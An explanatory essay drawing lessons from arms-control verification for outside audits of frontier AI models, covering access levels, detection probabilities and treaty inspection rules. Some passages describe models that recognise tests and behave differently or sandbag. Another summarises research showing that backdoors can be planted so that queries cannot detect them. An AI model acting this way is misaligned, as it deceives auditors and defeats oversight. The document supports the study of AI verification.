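# Remote Observation and On-Site Inspection of Frontier AI Models: Lessons from Arms Control

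## What it means to check from outside or from inside

Verification means finding out whether a party to an agreement keeps its commitments. Governments have verified one another's weapons for more than sixty years, using satellites and sending inspectors with tape measures into foreign missile bases. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now need verification too. A few companies build them and keep most of the details private. When such a company says its newest model gives no real help to someone making a biological weapon, regulators, customers and foreign governments have reason to check.

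How much verifiers can learn depends on how much access they are given. Remote observation means checking from outside, without entering a site or seeing a model's internals. On-site inspection means that inspectors visit a place the inspected party controls. Arms control treaties and arrangements for outsiders to examine AI models both allow many degrees of access between these two.

### From a commitment to a judgement

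*Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a United Nations panel of government experts, defines verification as gathering and analysing information and then judging whether a party is complying. Gathering useful information requires a commitment precise enough to check. The 2002 Moscow Treaty did not contain one. The United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on the last day of 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads to count. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) points out that neither side could confirm the other's figure, and that neither could violate the limit before that final day.

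Many agreements then require a declaration, in which each party reports what it has and where. A declaration helps even when it is false. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of long-range missiles. If Russia reported only a national total, a checker would have to know about many bases to disprove it, but a single visit could disprove a base-by-base list. Detailed lies also tend to contradict each other. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites for diversion to weapons, that it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed it as material for acid filtration.

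The next step is to gather evidence from satellites, sensors, visits or informants, and the last is to judge it. Arms controllers treat these two steps separately. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, reserves "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for the political decision about what the data mean. Inspectors under the bilateral US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties could report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation", partly to keep their visits calm and partly because whether something was a violation might depend on information they had not seen. Their government made that decision. According to Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, each state judged the other's compliance for itself, with no outside body to settle disputes. A state that found a violation could ask for an explanation, change its own forces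 in response or, at the extreme, leave the treaty.

### What counts as good enough

Verification systems are usually designed to detect a significant violation early enough to respond to it, rather than to catch every breach. During the arms talks of the 1970s, American officials considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant cheating in time to offset it. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective" verification, which would also detect smaller breaches that mattered only politically. Woolf finds that the two standards were similar in practice. Paul Nitze, defending a missile treaty before the Senate in 1988, promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful banned force undetected.

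The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) quantifies both "significant" and "early enough" for nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For "early enough", the agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else.

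- Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal: 7 to 10 days.
- Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel: 1 to 3 months.
- Low-enriched uranium: 3 to 12 months.

Inspection schedules follow from such estimates. Baker gives typical intervals of one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and a target of a 90% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive materials from declared sites. Critics say modern enrichment plants work faster than the schedule assumes.

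AI has no agreed counterpart to the 8 kilograms. "Early enough" is easier to apply to AI, because the obvious deadline is the decision to release a model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outsiders who see a model only after release cannot find a dangerous ability before it can do harm. They also worry about false negatives, in which a check misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

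### The ladder of access in arms control

The least intrusive way to check is by national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and signals intelligence. A state would run these with or without a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on them to verify their first agreements to limit nuclear arms, in 1972, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide forces from them.

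At the next level of access, the inspected party allows sensors to be installed. For example, IAEA inspectors count nuclear material once, close the containers with tamper-indicating seals and leave a camera running. If the seals and footage show that nobody has touched the material, the original count is still valid.

Checking from inside means sending people to the site. Under the 1991 START treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made routine visits to confirm the figures each side had declared. They could also arrive at short notice, pick a deployed missile at random and check that it carried no more warheads than the shared database listed. Short notice gives the host less time to hide anything.

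Routine and short-notice visits mostly go to declared places. A party that suspects a violation can instead demand a challenge inspection at short notice, which can cover places the host never declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these inspections anywhere, and the host has no right to refuse. But the United Nations panel observed that under some agreements states hardly ever use them, and that they work only if inspectors are sent to the right location, arrive before the evidence is gone and get real access.

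The last level of inspection is the resident inspector. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans measured outgoing loads that were large enough to hold a banned missile, and X-rayed some. Living there let them monitor the gate continuously, but they never went into the factory and learned rather little about what happened inside.

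### The ladder of access to an AI model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. When it processes an input, it computes more numbers, called activations. An auditor's access can range from all of these numbers to none of them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes its names for the main levels of access from software testing and adds some of its own.

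Black-box access lets an auditor send their own inputs to a model and study the outputs. The auditor can run standard tests and try to provoke harmful answers, by hand or with automated search. They can also try attacks developed on a different, openly available model, which is how several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began. However, they cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from a separate filter in front of it.

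Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An auditor who sees only outputs may be unable to tell whether a model firmly refused or nearly gave a forbidden answer. The probabilities can show the difference, and the auditor can use them to adjust the next attempt.

White-box access is full access to the system: its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in one number would alter the result), and the ability to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further. An auditor can use gradients to calculate which inputs will push the model towards failure, while a black-box tester has to search for them. Fine-tuning can restore abilities that the developer trained the model to hide, sometimes with only a few examples. The auditor can also examine what the model represents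 internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by matching their politics. A black-box tester can only look for flattery in conversations, but a white-box tester can check whether the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it does not, that is much better evidence that this kind of flattery will not occur. Casper and colleagues concede that these techniques are immature, and nobody yet knows how to analyse a whole large model this thoroughly.

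They also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any of these procedures through an interface but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison of techniques, this is the only ability the auditor loses. Building an interface that is both flexible and secure enough is still a research problem.

Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, and the results of the company's own tests. It lets an auditor trace a fault to the decision that caused it, or search the training data directly. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. This access alone doesn't let an auditor query the model, so it works best in combination with one of the other levels.

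An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. This working arrangement is not among the levels of access that Casper and colleagues describe, although they propose hosting auditors in secure rooms on a developer's premises and cite the IAEA's staff of more than 300 inspectors as precedent. Unlike someone who has only a file of documents, an embedded evaluator can follow up by asking an engineer why a test was dropped or requesting a record that the company had not thought to offer.

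Charnock and colleagues grade evaluators' access to models in three levels, from AL1 to AL3. In January 2026 most outside evaluators were still near the bottom of this scale. Charnock and colleagues found that they often got black-box access, little technical information and days instead of weeks for testing. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

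### Where the two ladders fail to match

| Arms control | Nearest form of AI access | Where the pairing breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means (satellites, 1972 agreements) | Black-box | A state needs no permission to use its own satellite; an auditor needs the company's permission to query an unreleased model |
| Installed sensors (IAEA cameras and seals) | Grey-box | A camera records continuously; grey-box signals describe only the auditor's own queries |
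| Declarations and facility plans | Outside-the-box | A treaty fixes what a state must declare; in a voluntary audit the company chooses |
| Routine visits (START) | White-box | Inspectors count and measure a missile; a white-box auditor can take the model apart and retrain it |
| Short-notice visits (START) | None in Casper and colleagues' scheme | The company usually sets the date |
| Challenge inspections (Chemical Weapons Convention) | None in Casper and colleagues' scheme | A guest cannot demand entry |
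| Resident inspectors (Votkinsk) | Embedded evaluator | The residents stayed outside the factory; the evaluator works inside the company |

Some of these gaps come from the object under inspection. The IAEA gives examples of how a host state can cheat, such as using dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing nuclear material from another plant for the length of an inspection. But uranium and missiles do not react to being inspected. A language model may recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently (evaluation awareness), or it may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). An AI auditor therefore has to allow for deception by the company and also by the model, possibly without the company's knowledge. According to Charnock and colleagues, access to the model's written reasoning can help because it sometimes shows whether a poor score reflects inability or something else.

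AI auditors also have to establish a different kind of fact from arms inspectors, who can count warheads. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues put it, the question for AI shifts from whether a substance is present to whether a capability is dangerous, and the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Ifft had already warned arms controllers about the word "capability", since any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry is capable of making biological weapons. Woolf calls even missile verification "almost always a matter of judgment", so the contrast should not be overstated. But disagreements about warheads mostly start after the count, whereas two competent testers can disagree about the measurement of a model itself, because the score depends on which questions they wrote and how hard they pushed the model.

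The remaining gaps come from who is inspecting whom. An auditor checking a company and a state checking another state need separate treatment, though both rest on consent. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reprints the principle that verification requires the explicit consent of the parties. A state gives its consent in a treaty and is bound by that treaty for as long as it remains a party. By contrast, companies invite most AI auditors, often without any legal duty to do so, and can offer less access the next time.

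Arms inspectors and AI auditors also differ in whom they work for. In a database of 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, so the inspector usually worked for the rival state. An AI auditor cannot back a report with military force or the threat of leaving a treaty. The auditor can publish, if the terms of access allow it, and otherwise depends on a regulator, a customer or the company itself to act.

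The two settings also call for different evidence. A company's auditor typically checks a particular claim about a particular model. A government checking a rival's promise to limit AI development would first have to find out which models exist. That is why Baker concentrates on verifying the specialised chips used for large training runs, and why Andersson Sundén and colleagues would start with power-grid data and chip exports, and send inspectors if something in those records looked wrong.

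## Theory: what an outside observer can establish, and why access is refused

An inspector can rarely open every container at a site, and an auditor can never put every possible question to a model, so both have to judge the whole from a sample. Probability theory gives the chance that a sample will expose a violation, provided the violation is somewhere in what they are sampling.

### The chance of catching a violation

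Suppose a site declares N sealed containers, the host has falsified r of them, and an inspector opens n at random. There are C(N, n) equally likely ways to choose n containers out of N. The inspector finds nothing only if all n come from the N − r honest containers, and there are C(N − r, n) ways for that to happen. The chance of catching at least one falsified container is therefore:

1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

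If 5 of 100 containers are falsified and an inspector opens 20, the chance of missing all five is (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 32%, so the chance of detection is about 68%. To reach 90%, the IAEA's target for the most sensitive nuclear material, the inspector would have to open 37. If the host had falsified only one container, opening 20 would catch it 20% of the time. Small-scale cheating is much harder to catch, which is one reason to design a system around significant violations.

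For an AI model, suppose that it gives a dangerous answer to a fraction p of queries, and that an auditor sends m queries drawn at random from the same mix that users send. Each answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all m are harmless with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, an auditor who sends 100,000 queries has about a 10% chance of seeing one. The auditor would need to send about three million to raise that chance to 95%. A service that answers a billion queries with that model would give about a thousand dangerous answers.

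Auditors can improve on these odds by searching for failures instead of sampling at random, just as inspectors can follow a tip. But Casper and colleagues point out that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter. Such tests have missed jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off). Because the auditor chooses the queries, the results also don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter a failure.

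Neither formula helps if the violation is outside the population being sampled. If the host keeps illegal material at an undeclared site, r is zero at the declared one, and the inspector could open all 100 containers without finding anything. Similarly, if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, p is zero during testing, whatever it is in ordinary use. Sending ten times as many queries would only make the auditor more confident in a wrong conclusion. A developer who knows the test questions can cause the same problem by correcting the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

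### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single dangerous answer, confirmed by an expert, shows that a model can produce it, but a harmless answer shows much less. Suppose a checker thinks it equally likely that the host has falsified five of 100 containers or none. If the checker opens 20 and finds none falsified, the probability of cheating falls from 50% to about 24%. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks a fault that appears in one answer in a million. After 100,000 harmless answers, the probability of the fault falls only from 50% to about 48%.

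Positive results can also mislead, because a model that has memorised the answers to a published test may look more capable than it is. The auditor can check for this by writing new questions, but further questions cannot rule out a behaviour that appears only outside tests.

The absence of a violation is easier to establish when the violation would be large and slow. If nobody sees a battleship under construction in any shipyard, there probably isn't one. Many of the claims that outsiders most want to check about AI models are also claims of absence, but a violation would have no such visible sign. An example is a company's assurance that its model is no help with biological weapons.

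### Behaviours that queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that queries are not enough to detect one kind of hidden behaviour. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application, and the bank's accuracy tests would still look normal.

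"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a model made with any training procedure. No efficient algorithm that only sends queries can tell the altered model from the honest one, or find even one input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

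The theorem concerns what a malicious trainer could do and does not estimate how often anyone does it. It covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and does not cover faults that models pick up by accident. The backdoor is hidden mainly from outsiders. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone who reads the model's internals, although even that reader could not work out an input that triggers it.

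They also proved a stronger result, in which even full access to the weights and training data does not reveal whether there is a backdoor. The proof covers only simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers, which the trainer tampers with to plant the backdoor. They left open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that most networks go through. To rule out the backdoor, an auditor would need evidence of how the trainer produced the random numbers, such as a cryptographic proof. That evidence comes from the training process, so an auditor with only the finished model would not have it.

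*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data has less power. The training process has to learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn the rule by running the same process. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to recover.

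Kaneko's argument is less reassuring for an audit of the company that built the model, because the company controls the weights and the random numbers as well as the data, which gives it options the argument does not cover. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which access to the weights does not supply. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a separate problem from detecting a backdoor.

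### Why an honest party may refuse

A party that is keeping its promises may still refuse inspectors, even though outside checks leave so much unsettled. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. An arms race is expensive, so both sides would be better off agreeing at the outset to the terms it would have led to. Unlimited inspections would remove the fear of cheating, so that fear alone cannot explain why they rarely do.

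They set this out as a game between two states. In each round, state A either offers state B a settlement or takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms. B chooses whether to admit monitors and whether to spend k on an attempt to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, in which case B's new strength becomes obvious. If it fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted monitors. B will keep a deal if:

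δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the total value the deal creates compared with no deal, and A can offer B up to that much for complying. G is how much better off B would be if newly armed than if caught and punished. δ discounts payoffs that arrive a round later. The left side is B's expected loss when cheating is discovered, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

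A needs a better chance of detecting failed attempts to arm if its rival could arm faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and there is no discount for delay. If an attempt to arm has a 10% chance of success per round, A needs at least a 22% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the chance of success is 20%, A needs at least a 62.5% chance.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum. If monitoring revealed too many of B's weaknesses, A would do better to exploit them than to keep the deal, so B will refuse monitoring that close. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

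The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 fit this account. They could limit large warships without inspections because the ships took years to build in open yards, where spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because civilian factories could switch to military production and conscripts could quickly fill out an army. Britain objected to inspection because its Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and that France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The powers made no agreement on air or land forces.

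Cold War negotiators faced the same choice. *The Verification Issue*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, explains that the SALT treaties counted missile launchers instead of warheads because counting warheads would have required inspections that Moscow refused. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. American officials devised a narrower plan before the two sides signed a treaty in 1987. The plan included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

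Coe and Vaynman judge how dangerous inspections were largely from what officials said at the time, which weakens this evidence because officials can use the risk of spying as an excuse. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their own military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Other explanations may also matter. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that both sides must first be open to a deal. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman later argued that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible. It would be strong evidence against the theory if states had made no deal on many weapons that they could inspect safely and would save money by limiting.

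The game fits company audits less well. If no threat like state A's backs the auditor, a company may refuse access even when granting it would do the company very little harm.

### What makes a technology hard to inspect

The danger of inspections depends on two features of the technology, which *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) calls distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly civilian equipment could be converted to military use. Integration is how widely both the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets in the process when integration is high.

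Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside to monitor it. But nuclear technology is not widely integrated. Nuclear plants are few and mostly separate from everything else, so a visit reveals little about a country's other forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

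Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. Space technology came to have both properties. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for, and a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

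The table applies the two variables to two older technologies and two parts of AI. Vaynman and Volpe classify missiles and biotechnology themselves. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) puts training clusters, the large groups of chips used to train AI models, uneasily between those two. Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI in general will fall into the dead zone, and the entry for weights extends that forecast.

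| Technology | Can an observer tell forbidden from permitted use? | How widely integrated is it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes; by the early 1970s they looked nothing like space-launch sites | Narrowly | Satellites can check the main limits |
| Biotechnology | Hardly; a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents | Very widely in civilian industry | A ban without a standing inspection system |
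| Training clusters | Partly; the building and its power use are visible, but the purpose of a training run is not | Widely, across research, products, intelligence and military work | Outsiders can find large sites, but need records or access to learn what runs there |
| Model weights | No; the same file can answer a vaccine question and a weapons question | Potentially across the whole economy and armed forces | Checking requires close access to a very valuable secret |

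Vaynman and Volpe tested their argument on 24 weapons technologies and found it held up well, but the AI forecast goes beyond that evidence. They left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these enabling technologies. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention in favour of their theory because the convention is hard to verify. That makes the theory harder to disprove, since an agreement in the dead zone does not count against it. A convention with working inspections would be a clearer counterexample.

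The two theories also differ on why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to do so in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets, and that better satellites had little to do with the agreement. If better monitoring technology made the difference, better tools could also make AI agreements possible, but they might not be enough if the 1972 agreement depended on a change in the weapon.

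One way out of the dead zone is to monitor something other than AI itself. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* argues that checks on specialised chips could become about as manageable as past nuclear verification. This would take substantial preparation, including developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and building a partial system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but then other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

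### Who decides what is adequate

Two sides can agree that the first formula gives a 68% chance of catching a host who has falsified five containers and still disagree about whether 68% is enough, which the formula cannot settle. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven. According to Daley, neither number was based on the science.

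*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) argues that judging whether a rival is cooperating is a political problem in its own right. In the test-ban talks, governments agreed on verification when the key players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought that workable checks would not be too burdensome. The talks failed partly because rivals who inspect each other are tempted to spy and cheat, and partly because opponents of a treaty used the real difficulties of verification to block it.

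Daley gives an example from the same talks. Exploding a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity muffles the seismic signal. Nobody disputed the physics, but whether a state could hide a test this way depended on the local geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity, and what other traces the test would leave. Opponents of a ban made assumptions that favoured the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out.

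Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, likewise found that technical arguments were misused for political ends when the superpowers renegotiated the checks for two other testing treaties in the 1980s. A less cynical explanation, from the peace research institute SIPRI, is that states, like individuals, tend to read evidence as confirming what they already believe.

Gallagher argues that disputes over whether verification is adequate are not really about technical limits. Better verification does seem to have helped settle some of them, as with the 1972 missile limits. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that domestic opponents have so much influence only because states refuse the intrusive inspections that would satisfy them. But Gallagher notes that the Reagan administration said a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified,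 so better verification would not have been enough in that case.

### How the problems feed one another

Daley combines these arguments and applies them to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and would allow the other to monitor it. Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification would then make each other worse:

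1. Each state fears what the other could infer from monitoring data, so it restricts the data.
2. Less data leaves more doubt about whether the other side is complying.
3. Domestic opponents point to that doubt and demand a stricter standard.
4. The stricter standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

AI speeds up this loop because an AI system that can detect a banned training run can also extract secrets from innocent-looking records. Repeated reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A state also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from data it hands over today. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

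Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system is filterable if it can separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and if the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore other secrets would not qualify. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

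The loop is still a hypothesis, since no such agreement exists to test it on. The 1987 missile treaty is evidence that the loop is not inevitable. A sensor that revealed less helped the two sides agree, and the demand for inspections narrowed over time. However, a missile's type is much simpler to report than the purpose of a training run. Daley's argument would look weaker if governments tried filtered monitoring of AI chips and then asked for no more access than before, and stronger if every improvement in the monitoring led to a new demand.

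Daley also assumes that both states want warning of each other's progress. A state that expects a lasting advantage from getting ahead has little reason to accept monitoring, however well the filter works. A filter also cannot control what a rival's intelligence service learns elsewhere. The rival could combine even a narrow, carefully checked report with satellite images, hiring records and data on electricity use.

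## Access levels written into arms control treaties

Despite these fears, governments have repeatedly signed treaties that let rivals photograph their missile silos, live beside a missile factory or take samples at a chemical plant. The texts show how much access each government was willing to grant on paper and what it kept back. Treaties that gave inspectors new rights usually also gave the inspected government new rights to hide something.

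### Satellites only

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), the first result of the SALT talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited defences against such missiles. Neither provided for inspectors, but identical clauses in both protected national technical means from interference and from "deliberate concealment measures".

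Satellite observation came without notice, so the host's main protection was an exemption from the concealment clause. Neither side had to change its current practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. The American delegation seems to have worried about this. Six days before the signing, it stressed that the clause should apply to places where submarines were fitted out or berthed, but this unilateral statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

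Many of the limits concerned things a satellite could see. Neither side could enlarge its missile silos by more than 10 to 15%. The ABM Treaty confined missile defences to areas with a radius of 150 kilometres. It also required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, a rule the Soviet Union later broke at Krasnoyarsk. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they were harder to monitor, but the Soviet Union refused, so the Interim Agreement left them out.

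The ABM Treaty also set up a commission where either side could raise ambiguous situations or unintended interference with its satellites. The other side could choose whether to supply information in reply.

An AI developer could make similar promises to an outside tester, agreeing not to block the tester's accounts or train its model to recognise the tester's questions.

### Inspectors at the gate

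The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. After an initial count, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. The visits covered declared bases and support sites, including ones that had closed, but not missile factories.

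The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gave the host little time to prepare. A team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport and named the site to be inspected, and the host had to take them there within nine hours. The host could reject individual inspectors but not the visit. The team then had 24 hours to inspect the site, which the host could agree to extend by eight hours.

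Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned missile, one of its stages or its launcher. They could only measure smaller containers from the outside, to confirm that they were too small to hold any of these items. They could examine the missiles themselves only from the outside. If inspectors wanted a photograph, their escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

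The factory at Votkinsk needed a separate arrangement because it still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, that closely resembled the banned SS-20. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres.

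The Soviet side had to declare every shipment large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 before it reached the gate. The resident Americans could weigh, measure and X-ray these loads. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and look inside, with the missile still in place and an escort watching. These openings backed up an imaging system that could cover every canister, and would have been a weak check by themselves. If, hypothetically, the factory had shipped 80 canisters in a year and five had held banned missiles, the Americans would have had about a 42% chance of opening at least one of the five.

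The United States assembled no comparable missile, so in return Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for a banned American one. Both countries would lose the right to monitor a factory if neither assembled a lookalike missile in any 12-month period after the treaty's second year, because they had granted this access only to make sure that banned missiles weren't being passed off as permitted lookalikes.

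The INF Treaty also made satellites more useful. For up to three years, either side could name one of the other's bases for longer-range mobile missiles, six times a year. Within six hours of the request, the host had to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles into the open, then leave them there until twelve hours after the request. This let satellites observe the missiles without an inspector going to the base. An AI company could do something comparable by switching off the filters in front of a model so that an outside tester could query it directly.

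### Counting warheads and sharing flight data

START, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons. The equipment was still simple. The US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allots each American team five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones. The *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*, an annex to the treaty's inspection protocol, allowed inspectors to check the host's declared figures and confirm that the site held no other weapons. The second right matters because a correct list of ten missiles does not rule out an eleventh in the next building.

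New START took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026, after Russia had suspended its participation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the treaty replaced nine earlier types of inspection with two. Inspectors could make up to ten Type One visits a year to bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, where they could count the warheads on a missile. They could also make up to eight Type Two visits a year to inspect weapons that were not deployed. Each missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number, which inspectors could check against the shared records.

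Supporters had to explain why the new treaty allowed only 18 inspections a year when START had allowed 28. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation answered that there were now 35 sites to inspect instead of 70, and quoted Admiral Mullen's statement that there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility. Dividing inspections by sites gives a smaller increase, from 0.40 per site a year to 0.51. The rate doubles only if each Type One inspection counts as two, because it checked data that used to take two inspections. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the new treaty's two types of inspection together gathered everything the old nine types did, except data that the new treaty no longer required.

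The treaties also covered telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. START required both sides to broadcast it without encryption, with limited exceptions, and to hand over recordings. New START required only an exchange of data on up to five launches a year. Telemetry is arguably a closer match for grey-box access than the IAEA's cameras are, because it consists of readings from inside the tested object and the owner can easily withhold them.

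### From declared material to any location

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, is the basis for inspections in states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Routine inspectors may measure nuclear material, take samples and examine records, but they may go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed in advance. They must give at least 24 hours' notice for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for most others. The agency can make some routine visits unannounced, chosen by random sampling, but it should tell the state the general periods when to expect them whenever practicable.

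The state can also turn down a proposed inspector and send its own officials along on every visit. Inspectors can't operate equipment or give orders to the staff. The agreement limits the agency's inspection time. For reactors, for example, the yearly maximum is one sixth of one inspector's working year for each reactor in the country.

Under INFCIRC/153, the agency can seek a special inspection if it finds the state's information inadequate, including at places outside the agreed points. The two sides must consult at once, but access to additional locations requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the matter goes to a formal dispute procedure, or to the agency's governing board when the need is urgent. The agency can therefore ask about undeclared sites, but doing so means a confrontation with the state.

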